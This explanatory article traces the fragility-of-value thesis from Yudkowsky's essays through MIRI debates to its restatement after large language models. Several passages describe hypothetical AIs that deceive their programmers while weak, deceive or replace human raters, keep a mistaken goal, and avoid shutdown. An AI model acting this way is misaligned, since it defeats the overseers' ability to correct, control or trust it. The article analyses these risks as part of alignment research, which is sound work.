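# How proponents restated the fragility-of-value thesis after large language models

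## What the fragility-of-value thesis says

The fragility-of-value thesis is the claim that if a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) optimises the future for human values with even one important part missing or distorted, that future can lose almost all its value. In this literature, to optimise means to search for the actions that make some number as high as possible, and a utility function is the rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, originated the thesis and developed it in blog essays from 2007 onwards. It became a standard argument for thinking that a machine far more capable than people would be dangerous unless its makers got its goals right in detail.

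When Yudkowsky wrote the original essays, no program could discuss right and wrong in ordinary English. Large language models later did this fairly well, and since about 2022 people have disagreed over what the thesis originally claimed. To follow that dispute, readers need some familiarity with the essays and a few distinctions that Yudkowsky did not always draw in them.

### The essay "Value is Fragile"

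Yudkowsky's main claim in *Value is Fragile* (January 2009) is that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". A goal system is whatever in an agent ranks outcomes and so determines what the agent does; metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals. He said the claim relied on more of his earlier writing than any other, and estimated that a full defence would go back through three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Instead of attempting one, he described some imaginary minds, each with nearly all of human values.

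One of Yudkowsky's imagined minds lacks only boredom, by which he meant the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It uses nearly all the other human standards to choose a single, highly optimised experience, which may well be splendid, and replays it until the end of time, as far out into space as it can reach. Another mind keeps the feelings that people most enjoy but drops the idea that the feelings should be about something. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done none of these things. The last mind lacks experience itself, so it makes genuine discoveries but nobody is there to savour them. Yudkowsky admitted he did not quite know whether such a mind is possible.

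Yudkowsky wrote that human value has more than one dimension whose loss would make the future worthless, but that "not every single blow will shatter all value". The headline claim needs a further premise, that an AI made without great care would probably miss at least one of these critical dimensions, and the essay asserts this more than it argues for it. The essay's examples also remove a dimension entirely, and none covers a mind with somewhat less taste for novelty than people have.

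In much of the essay, Yudkowsky answered readers who expect a value missing from an AI's goals to emerge on its own. He argued that a superintelligence would find endless repetition pointless only if its goal system already counted repetition as a fault. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips and has no reason to stop just because paperclips are dull. Another objection is that natural selection would force boredom on any successful mind, since exploration is useful. Yudkowsky answered that most agents built to maximise a utility function would explore for as long as exploring was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. He considered the human appetite for novelty for its own sake a peculiarity of how evolution happened to build people. Other readers would welcome a galaxy of strange beings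 with incomprehensible pursuits. He replied that he would too, but that this welcome is itself a human value, which only some humans have, and that nothing would work to bring about such a galaxy if the value disappeared.

### The Outcome Pump

The argument for expecting someone to leave a part out is older. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky described an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set different chances of a reset for different outcomes. If the pump resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, a fair coin will come up tails at odds of 99 to 1. If the chance of a reset falls slightly with each extra dollar a machine pays out, the user will tend to get the largest possible payout without knowing beforehand how large that is. The pump has no mind and takes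 no instructions in English.

A building is on fire with the user's elderly mother inside, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. The user holds up a photograph so that the pump's scanners can identify her, and sets the chance of a reset to fall as her distance from the centre of the building increases. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the sky. Her body is now far from the centre, so the chance of a reset is low. As a safeguard, the pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and any outcome in which the user presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1. This makes it unlikely that the user will press the button, and a burning beam falls on the user before they can.

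Suppose the user had ruled out explosions by penalising any outcome that spreads the building's materials over too large a volume. The mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could also rule out crumbling walls, or a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire is out, but there is no obvious point at which the list of exclusions would be complete.

Yudkowsky explains why the patching never ends. Nobody has a stored rule against blowing up a building with one's mother in it. People foresee that she would die and reject the plan for that reason, though mostly the plan never occurs to them. Each patch records one such judgement, and the user would need one for every way the mother might end up outside. The user also cares about her health and state of mind, not only her survival. The user would accept the death of the family dog to save her but would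 still count it as a loss, and would not accept another person's death in exchange for her life, unless perhaps that person were a convicted murderer or died trying to save her. Which of these judgements the user will need depends on how events unfold, which the user cannot foresee.

The conclusion is therefore that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie is safe only if it already judges outcomes as the wisher does, and then the wisher doesn't need to wish for anything in particular.

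The pump does exactly what it is set to do. It has no understanding of the user and no goal of its own, so the fault lies entirely in what the user entered. Taken alone, the parable is about the difficulty of writing down what one wants, although Yudkowsky insisted in a note added in May 2024 that it concerns what an AI would have to want, not what it could understand.

### Complexity and fragility

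People often use "fragility" to cover two different claims. One of them, complexity of value, is the claim that human values have no short description. Length of description here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A very short program can produce a million alternating ones and zeros, but almost certainly no such program can produce a given record of a million coin tosses. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value*, a reference page from the mid-2010s, illustrates the claim with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, just distribution, adventure and a good reputation.

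Yudkowsky argued that reducing human values to a single one, such as happiness, looks good only while the optimiser is weak. A system that can push the world only slightly towards freedom might do so for the sake of happiness, because a little more freedom can make a person a little happier. A very powerful system that gives weight to happiness and none to freedom has better options, and its best outcome is a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

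Yudkowsky also offered a counting argument. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most long strings have no short description. Fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, and the real proportion is far smaller. This is true, but it is limited evidence that human values have no short description, because nobody drew them at random from the space of possible strings. Some things that look intricate, such as the motions of the planets, follow from a few lines of mathematics. The history of failed attempts to reduce human values to something simple is probably better support. Yudkowsky's examples are Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce it to the compression of sensory information.

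The fragility thesis adds that leaving out part of human values is ruinous. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's essays, compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend they wanted. Because a phone number is so short, the example also shows that something can be fragile without being complex. A photograph is complex but not fragile, since it takes a lot of data to store but a few wrong pixels hardly spoil it. Evidence that values are complex is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a slightly wrong version of them is worthless, although Yudkowsky combined the two claims in a hypothetical definition of happiness that loses all its value when it loses a twentieth of its length. The pessimistic argument needs both claims, because complexity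 is the reason to expect that something will be left out, and the omission would be ruinous only if values are also fragile.

### Four tasks

"Giving an AI human values" can mean several different things, and most of the later disagreement depends on which meaning someone had in mind. For example, a family might have an AI plan and order its dinners. The father is allergic to shellfish, the daughter has stopped eating meat, the grandmother wants soup on Fridays, and nobody wants the same dish two nights in a row.

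The AI may know all this. Its world model, the part that makes predictions, may accurately predict which dinners will please the family and which will put the father in hospital. But we can't infer from this what the AI will order, because someone trying to poison the father would want the same information.

The parents' having a usable description of what the family wants is a separate matter. Such a description would be a set of rules, or a scoring program, that gives the right verdict on any menu. MIRI's writers called this value identification or value specification, and Yudkowsky, in *Value identification problem* (2015), defined it as pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from other outcomes. If the parents write the rules by hand and forget the one about repetition, the family gets the highest-scoring dinner every night. The parents could try to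 get the description from the AI, which already has the answers. But the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), stressed that an AI's private understanding is not yet a description people can use, because the AI might lie or stay silent. The parents need a function they can see and consult.

Suppose the parents have an excellent description of their values. The AI still has to hold those values, meaning that they govern its choices. Months of star ratings may have produced a system that orders whatever earns five stars. For a long time this makes no difference to the menus. Then the son takes over the rating, and the AI orders ice cream for dinner. It could have predicted the parents' objection word for word, and their description would have ranked ice cream near the bottom, but neither affected what the AI ordered. Making an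 AI's choices follow given values is called instilling them, or value loading.

Pointing tries to instill values without the list. The AI already represents "what this family wants for dinner" because it needs that notion to make predictions, so the parents try to make its choices depend on that notion, whatever it contains. If this works, nobody has to remember the rule about repetition. The difficulty is distinguishing the intended notion from similar ones. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), Yudkowsky considered an AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person sets out objects as training examples, and a second presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The presses are meant to teach "strawberry", but they fit "whatever makes this person believe there is a strawberry" just as well. They fit "whatever gets the button pressed" even better, because that notion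 also covers mistakes, such as when the second person slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf a strawberry. A capable AI that has learned one of these other notions could satisfy it with a plastic strawberry, or with a small robot that presses the button. Yudkowsky did not think the problem hopeless and suggested, among other things, having the AI ask which notion its makers meant, or keeping its plans close to the examples they had approved.

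### Language models and training on human feedback

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of human writing. Predicting what people write takes a good deal of knowledge about them, including what they admire and what they are ashamed of. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that current AIs must therefore understand what people mean by honesty or helpfulness at a very early stage, but he allows that a system can understand these concepts without being motivated by them.

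The developers then shape how the model responds. They usually tune it to follow instructions before turning to human judgements, the sequence used in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Annotators see two answers to the same query and choose the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this step commonly assumes the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Equal scores therefore mean an even chance, and a lead of about 2.2 means nine chances in ten. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. According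 to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), they can repeat the cycle and use new judgements to improve the reward model.

Predicting text gives the model knowledge of what people want. The reward model is a rough description of what people want, which the developers fitted to examples instead of writing by hand. The last step is an attempt to instill those wants in the model. It has the strawberry problem, with an annotator's click in place of the button, because answers that only seem good to annotators earn the same score as answers that are good.

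In the 2007 parable, the user of the Outcome Pump could not enter "get my mother out, in the sense that any decent person would mean". A current language model, asked to rank the possible rescues, would put the exploding gas main last. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger hold that this does not solve the main difficulty, which was always getting an AI to care. The 2009 wording gives them some support, since the "inheritance" in its headline claim belongs to a goal system and not to a store of knowledge. The parable fits their position less well, because the only thing wrong with the pump was the description its user gave it. This leaves open whether the later statements put the same thesis more clearly or give up a part of it that language models have made hard to defend.

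## What proponents said was difficult, 2008 to 2017

Between 2008 and 2017, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI wrote often about why it would be hard to give an AI human values. Sometimes they stressed the difficulty of describing those values and sometimes the difficulty of getting an AI to act on them, and the emphasis often depended on whom they were answering. Critics such as Barnett rely on the passages about describing values, while MIRI's writers rely on those about getting an AI to act on them.

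### Smiling faces

The most disputed example began as a reply to Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist. In 2001 Hibbard suggested building fairly simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their "innate emotional values", so that human happiness rewarded the machines and human unhappiness punished them. The plan resembles today's use of reward models, which also learn from human reactions and then help train a more capable system.

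In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a book chapter he drafted in 2006, Yudkowsky warned that programmers could fail by choosing the wrong target or by missing the right one. A programmer who builds communism into an AI because they expect communism to make people happy has chosen the wrong target. The AI might discover that its makers were mistaken about the orbits of the planets, but it could not reconsider communism, because the programmer gave it a fixed decision and no way to re-examine the reasons for it.

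Yudkowsky used Hibbard's plan as his example of missing the target, and he explained it with a story about tanks that he said might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network also correctly sorted all of another 100 photographs that they had kept back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

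A network that recognises smiles could go wrong in the same way. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work as intended. Once it is much smarter than its makers and can build things molecule by molecule, it may find that tiny pictures of smiling faces also count, because nobody trained it to reject them, and fill the galaxy with them.

Yudkowsky expected readers to object that the AI would know its makers hadn't meant this. He answered that nobody gives the AI its code to review and send back if it is wrong, because "The code is the AI." In his correspondence with Hibbard, he added that a neural network the size of a galaxy would have sorted the tank photographs just as badly. Programmers could try to make the AI take their possible mistakes into account, but he called this a major technical challenge. For instance, if they defined a mistake as anything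 that leaves them dissatisfied, the AI might rewrite their brains to make them satisfied. The chapter therefore already describes an AI that could know what people meant without acting on it, although the problem still comes from what the programmers put into the code.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one kind of neural network. He also thought the example contradicted itself, since it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. A later critic quoted this objection in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* and thought most lay people would share it.

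Yudkowsky replied at length in *Magical Categories* in August 2008. He agreed that telling two pictures apart is trivial, but argued that deciding which new pictures belong with the old examples of smiles is much harder, because the examples fit an enormous number of rules. For instance, a black-and-white picture two pixels wide and two high has only 16 possible versions, but there are 65,536 ways to sort those 16 into smiles and non-smiles. Labeling ten of them still leaves 64 ways to sort the rest. Yudkowsky's own example was a picture 256 pixels on each side, for which there are 2^(2^65,536) possible sortings.

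Suppose an AI is trained on three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. It later meets a fourth smile, some galaxies and some molecular smiley faces. Of these, one rule accepts only the fourth smile and another also accepts the molecular faces, but both fit every training label. Which rule the AI adopts depends on how it generalises, and more intelligence does not by itself make it generalise as its makers would.

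Yudkowsky also argued that people judge what counts using values that the examples never involved. He mentioned Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose relatives fought in court over whether doctors should keep her alive. An AI that had studied pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not work out from them whether ending her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures.

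Critics have most reason to quote his conclusion that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". "Friendly AI" was his name for an AI that reliably benefits people, and by communication he meant conveying the boundaries of a category like "good" when no set of training examples can fully mark them out. He thought novices saw the problem as forcing an AI to do what people want instead of following its own desires. He also mocked the idea that one could solve the problem by training a classifier on good and bad things and connecting it to a system that maximises expected utility. He objected only to the classifier and did not question whether the system would pursue whatever the classifier marked as good.

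This is strong evidence that in 2008 Yudkowsky thought describing values was hard. It doesn't show that he was thinking only about what an AI knows, because the category in his example is the AI's goal, so successfully communicating the category means giving the AI the right goal.

In a second scenario in the post, Hibbard succeeds in conveying a concept that covers exactly the human expressions he would call smiles. Even then, the AI would behave well only while pleasing people was its best way to get smiles. Later it would remove people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies. Instilling has worked in this case, because the AI has learned the intended concept and pursues it faithfully, but the outcome is still a failure because smiles were never what Hibbard really valued.

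A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out a further danger. An AI could get only a few smiles by pleasing its programmers, far fewer than it could produce once it was powerful. A weak AI that recognised this would have a much better reason to behave well, which was to deceive the programmers. It would understand them well enough to do so, and might even tell them that it had grasped the morality behind their efforts to train it.

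### Goal first, understanding later

All of this assumes a particular order of events. Programmers write a "seed" AI, a program less capable than they are but able to improve itself. They choose its goal while it still understands human language and wishes crudely at best. It then improves itself until it understands people better than they understand themselves, but by then the programmers can no longer change it against its will. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) therefore described the task as making an AI want what people want before it "self-improves beyond our capacity to control it".

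Proponents argued that an AI would not correct its goal just because it came to understand what its makers had meant. Suppose an AI whose goal is to have as many tiny smiling faces as possible learns that its programmers wanted happy people, and considers adopting their goal instead. It would judge the change by its current standard, the number of tiny smiling faces. An AI that wanted happy people would make far fewer faces, so it would keep the goal it has. Its new knowledge of people would only make it better at predicting how they will react.

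Rob Bensinger argued in 2013 that programmers could not avoid this difficulty by telling a seed AI to adopt human values once it was clever enough to know what they are. They would have to write that instruction in code too, including a test by which the AI could recognise human values, and they would have to write the test before they had an AI that could understand the request. The mature AI's intelligence would not be available to them when they were deciding how to build the seed it grows from.

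The argument is strongest if AI becomes uncontrollable soon after it learns to understand language, as some people around MIRI expected. When MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, one LessWrong contributor judged that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". On that view, people would have almost no time with a machine that could explain their values to them and that they could still safely retrain.

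Language models learn about people from text before developers train them to behave in particular ways, so the part of the argument that depends on an ignorant seed AI does not apply to them. The part about an AI's reluctance to give up its existing goal could still apply if training gives the model a goal its developers did not intend.

### Learning values from people

Yudkowsky did not think anyone would have to write out all of human morality by hand. Before the 2008 texts, he and others had proposed getting the values from people themselves.

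In 1982 I. J. Good, the mathematician who first described an intelligence explosion, imagined giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical and of people discussing ethics. The machine would use them to form general theories of ethics detailed enough to apply to most realistic situations. Hibbard's 2001 proposal also had the machine learn from people. He revised it in 2004 so that expressions of human agreement would improve the machine's idea of happiness, which would then guide its behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that even if this worked, the AI might produce crowds of things resembling programmers, all saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

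Yudkowsky had himself been working on designs since 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the features and architecture he thought a benevolent AI would need. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more like those they wished they were. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agreed.

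The idea relies on the fact that someone can want cake and also want to stop wanting it. An AI that looked only at her behaviour would bring her cake, but one that looked at what she would want on reflection might not. The programmers would specify whose wishes the AI should examine and how it should extrapolate them, without needing to know the answer themselves. This is a form of pointing, since it identifies the values by reference to people and leaves the AI to find out what they are.

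In *What I Think, If Not Why* (December 2008), Yudkowsky insisted that a well-designed AI would not value "a bag of things that the programmers think are good ideas", such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. He was growing impatient with readers who missed this point. He called it the first, last and middle thing he said about Friendly AI, and noted that he had discussed it at length in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In a 2011 conference paper on complex value systems, he argued that Friendly AI was solvable, but not simply or trivially, and recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as the basis for further reflection.

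Proponents therefore did consider the possibility that an AI could learn values, but Yudkowsky denied that a simple version of this would work. Someone would still have to specify the learning procedure before the AI could understand what the procedure was for. The tank and smile examples are meant to show that a procedure can look right in testing but have learned something other than what was intended.

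### The Golem Genie

Of the papers from this period, the chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm is most plainly about the difficulty of describing what people want. Both worked at MIRI, and they wrote the chapter for a scholarly collection on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They wrote in their abstract, "Unfortunately, it is difficult to specify what we want."

They asked readers to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe, without exception, until the end of time. If nobody has supplied principles that cover every situation, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as its master tells it. The genie recognises only precise specifications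 of rules and values.

Muehlhauser and Helm then considered what a machine with the genie's properties might do under several moral theories. If its goal is pleasure, it may fill its surroundings with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. A more precise definition of pleasure doesn't obviously help. Some neuroscientists think pleasure is a kind of gloss that certain brain regions add to a sensation, and a machine could rebuild people's brains to add as much of it as possible to the sensation of lying motionless on the ground. A machine that minimises suffering could kill everyone painlessly. If the goal is to satisfy people's desires, it may be easier for the machine to change the desires than to satisfy them, particularly as people want inconsistent things and often compete for the same things.

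Muehlhauser and Helm argued that adding rules would not solve the problem either. A machine would treat rules outside its goals as obstacles, and might delete them or build another machine without them. If programmers instead put a rule such as "do not harm humans" among its goals, they would have to define "harm" and "humans", and would face the same difficulty as with pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm repeated the tank story as a warning against learning from examples and concluded that "goal system designs must be explicit to be safe".

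Muehlhauser and Helm cited experiments as well as thought experiments. In one study, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked for his reasons, but sometimes they secretly gave him the other one. Very few of the men noticed, and those who did not readily explained a choice they had never made. Some said they liked the woman's smile when the woman they had picked looked solemn. Muehlhauser and Helm also cited patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. One patient stood up after the word "walk" reached only his right hemisphere, and when asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

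These experiments are good evidence that people cannot write down what they value just by introspecting. They are much weaker evidence that a machine could not learn those values, because it could study what people do and how they react instead of relying on their explanations.

Muehlhauser and Helm took this possibility seriously despite their warning about examples. They pointed to algorithms from 2004 that could estimate a person's values from inconsistent choices by treating the inconsistencies as random errors. They suggested neuroscience might do better. The brain appears to choose partly by deliberation and partly by habit, and the habits may account for many of the inconsistencies. Researchers could try to set aside the choices that come from habit and recover a more coherent set of values from the rest. Those values might then become simpler when people reflected on them, and so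 easier to put into a machine.

Their closing list of open problems mostly concerns how to obtain the right values. They asked whose values an AI should extrapolate, which method it should use and how far different people's values would converge. But they also asked how anyone could implement the resulting values in a machine's goal system, and how confident people could be that the machine would keep those values while improving itself. These last two questions are about instilling values, and would remain even if someone had a perfect description of the right ones.

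### Understanding without caring

In 2013 Yudkowsky listed the complexity and fragility of value among five theses that supported MIRI's concerns. To illustrate how accurate a goal has to be, he compared a slightly wrong set of values to a phone number with nine of its ten digits right. Bensinger defended the five theses later that year, but he was answering people who thought that accuracy would come without deliberate effort.

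Richard Loosemore argued that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would also understand what people meant. If a machine could not tell the difference between maximising human pleasure and putting everyone on a dopamine drip, he argued, it would misunderstand much else, including which end of a weapon to point at an enemy, and would be too confused to become powerful.

Bensinger accepted that a superintelligence would know what humans value, but he denied that this would make it safe, since "superintelligence only implies that the genie's map can compass your true values". The "map" is the AI's world model, which does not determine its goals. Bensinger stated this knowing-but-not-caring argument clearly, long before language models could discuss ethics.

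Bensinger thought that programming an AI to understand a request to be friendly would be at least as difficult as programming the friendliness directly. He considered programmers who first solve the general problem of what sentences mean, then build an AI that follows the real meaning of instructions, and then tell it to satisfy their preferences. This sounds much like instructing a language model. Bensinger listed seven problems with the approach, several of them about understanding. The seed AI would need to understand language before anyone could tell it to start understanding language. Meaning might be thousands of separate problems with no common solution, and it might turn out to be harder than ethics.

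Another of the seven is about motivation. Even if the seed AI understood its instructions, he wrote, the "do" part of "do what you're told" would leave "a lot of dangerous wiggle room". He listed this separately from the problems of understanding, so he did not think solving those would be enough. But more of the list is about understanding than obedience.

His explanation of how an AI would come to have the wrong motives also depends on the difficulty of describing the right ones. Programmers must give the seed AI criteria for recognising the right values, and if one of these is slightly off, "we lose the world". The finished AI's fault is that it doesn't care about the right goal, but this is because its programmers couldn't describe that goal precisely enough to make the AI care about it.

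Bensinger thought capability would be easier to improve than friendliness for a related reason. A machine that is slightly better at improving itself can build on that advantage, and it will get rewards from the world for being cleverer. It is hard to arrange a similar process that reliably rewards a machine for better answers to ethical dilemmas, partly because people would need to know which answers were better.

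### Value loading and value identification

By 2015 MIRI's writers called the task of getting the right values into an AI the "value loading problem". Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, credited the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky defined the problem as constructing superintelligences that want good outcomes.

Yudkowsky argued from David Hume's observation that statements about what is do not by themselves establish what ought to be. He compared two futures, one with a civilisation of strange and mostly happy minds spread across the galaxies and one with nearly all matter turned into paperclips. If a mind prefers the civilisation, one can trace where that preference entered its design and imagine an otherwise identical mind that prefers the paperclips. Both minds may have the same accurate beliefs, so the right preference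 "takes an extra fact beyond the AI having an accurate model of reality".

This argument shows that the right values will not appear automatically, but not that they are hard to supply. Yudkowsky then asked why, if an AI can have any goal, people could not just program the one they wanted. He answered that "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted". He again used the example of smiley faces, this time produced by an AI that learns values from scenes its programmers have labelled as valuable. So although the essay defines the problem as one of motivation, it still attributes the difficulty to the gap between the labels and what the programmers meant by them.

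He also stressed that the AI programs of 2015 were too limited to show most of the expected failures, so there was no way to test solutions, and that people might have to succeed on the first attempt with something more intelligent than themselves. He said nobody had proposed a full solution, even in principle. Some goals, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible, were easy to program but unlikely to be safe. Nobody knew how to write code for the goals that might turn out well, such as carrying out humanity's extrapolated volition.

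Yudkowsky's mid-2010s reference pages on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, do not make clear which task he considered harder. On the page about complexity of value, he distinguished it from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI need not do the right thing automatically. He reasoned that even if AIs can have bad goals, building a nice one might not be especially hard if the right thing were "very simple to encode". The difficulty in this passage comes largely from how much the programmers would have to encode. He summarised complexity as the claim that AI preferences have no "simple and non-meta solution", which leaves room for an indirect one such as extrapolation.

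The strawberry example of 2016, by contrast, is about the difficulty of directing an AI toward a particular goal. Putting a strawberry on a pedestal is about as simple as a goal can be, and it requires no theory of human morality. Yudkowsky still thought it hard to give an AI this goal and not a similar one, so the goal's complexity cannot be the reason. The problem would remain even if the AI already knew exactly what a strawberry was. His 2015 definition of value identification falls somewhere in between, since he wrote of pinpointing valuable outcomes "to an advanced agent" but did not say whether a description that only people could consult would count.

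### Where the texts place the difficulty

In the kind of AI these writers mostly imagined, describing values was almost the same as instilling them. Muehlhauser and Helm explained in a footnote that by "goal system" they meant a future design with a utility function that assigns values to states of the world, rather than the reinforcement learning agents of their day, whose only goal was to maximise reward. Writing such a function sets the AI's goals, so a mistake in describing values becomes a mistake in those goals. The writers therefore had little reason to separate the two tasks, and readers on both sides can now find passages that seem to support them.

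*Magical Categories*, Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter and the Arbital passage on complexity present description as the main difficulty. Bensinger's reply to Loosemore and Yudkowsky's 2015 essay give the most prominence to motivation, although both trace bad motives back to a specification that went wrong. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also combines description and motivation. Extrapolated volition and the strawberry example are about pointing.

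The texts show that MIRI's writers had argued for years before language models began to answer moral questions well that an AI could understand people and still not want what people want. The texts give less support to the stronger claim that describing values was never part of the difficulty. Muehlhauser and Helm explicitly called specification difficult. Bensinger, who most clearly distinguished understanding from caring, also expected that getting a seed AI to understand a request to be friendly would be at least as hard as programming friendliness itself.

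## The proponents' account: the thesis was always about what an AI wants

From 2022 onwards, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger restated their position several times, often in reply to people who thought language models had disproved it. They hold that a powerful AI was always going to know what people value, and that the problem was always making it want the same things. Some of the restatements only reword an old idea, while others change how much of the argument depends on human values being complicated.

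### Any survivors

The first of these restatements, *AGI Ruin*, came in June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as widely capable as a person, to kill everyone. He began by saying he would accept an AGI that carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not require it to have exact human values, a proof of safety or good answers to moral dilemmas. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he wrote. Alignment is the usual name for getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend.

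This changes the content as well as the wording. In 2009 Yudkowsky asked whether the future would contain anything of worth. A future in which people survive but live the same splendid day forever would be a near-total loss by the 2009 standard and a success by the 2022 one. The argument for extinction also assumes only that an AI's goals give it no reason to keep people alive and that it has a use for the things they live on. The AI doesn't have to have nearly all human values and lack one. Yudkowsky took the second assumption for granted under the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek resources and avoid being switched off.

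He thought even this low standard couldn't be met, because nobody knew how to give an AI any particular goal. Training adjusts a network until it scores well on some measure, but the network may end up pursuing something else. Natural selection, for example, "trained" humans on their number of surviving descendants, but humans invented contraception. If the AI does learn to want a high score from its human judges, it can get one by deceiving or replacing them. Yudkowsky made the same point using a webcam as an example. No rule about what the picture should look like is safe, because some situations that would produce the right picture would also kill the people outside the frame.

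*AGI Ruin* also gives a reason why knowledge should be easier to train than goals. A false belief leads an AI to make bad predictions, which training corrects. A wrong goal that matches the right one on every training example causes no error, so training does not correct it. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. Bensinger made a similar argument in 2013, that the world rewards a machine for being cleverer but not for being kinder. The 2022 version applies the idea to how developers train neural networks.

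The list's other recurring difficulty is that people must succeed the first time. They can experiment on weak systems, but an AI able to kill everyone is by definition more capable than the ones they tested, and a fatal mistake with it would leave nobody to try again.

Yudkowsky then distinguished two kinds of AI that people might try to build. One is a "Sovereign", which wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so people could safely let it run the future even if they couldn't stop it. The other is a corrigible AI, which doesn't share all of people's values but lets them correct it or shut it down. He thought both were unworkable, for different reasons.

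Yudkowsky argued that a Sovereign is unworkable because human values are too complicated to write out by hand and also "unteachable" on the first try. Their complexity matters much less for a corrigible AI, which would let people shut it down. The obstacle there is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. He compared training an AI to accept shutdown anyway with teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic that 222 + 222 is 555. The lesson might hold on the training examples, but he expected it to fail on new problems. He reported that MIRI had looked for a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself, and had failed to find one.

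The fragility thesis, in its original form, is therefore an argument against trying to build a Sovereign. It gives little reason not to build a corrigible AI, whose values everyone expects to be imperfect. Yudkowsky warned that people confuse themselves about alignment by switching between the two projects without noticing, and they can do this just as easily when discussing the fragility thesis.

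Some of the 2022 list is still about describing values. Yudkowsky wrote that people who rate an AI's answers make systematic mistakes, so an AI that learned perfectly from their ratings would be wrong about what they want. He argued that if it were powerful enough, acting on that mistaken view would kill them. In this argument, the AI wants exactly what it was trained to want, and the error is in the ratings.

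### Aiming at anything at all

Soares, now MIRI's president, put even less weight on the choice of goal. He wrote that he had long thought "the lion's share" of the alignment problem was "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and that deciding what to point it at was the lesser task. Barnett quoted this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* as an example of MIRI's position.

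Soares expected that the first minds people build would probably be a tangle of habits and partial drives, and that what such a mind eventually did would depend on how it resolved the conflicts between them. He explained this because some readers had taken him to mean that an AI would have a "goal slot", a place in its design that holds a single objective, and that the challenge was to put the right objective there. Soares thought a full superintelligence would have resolved most of its internal conflicts and would act more or less as if it had one goal, but by then it would not let anyone change that goal.

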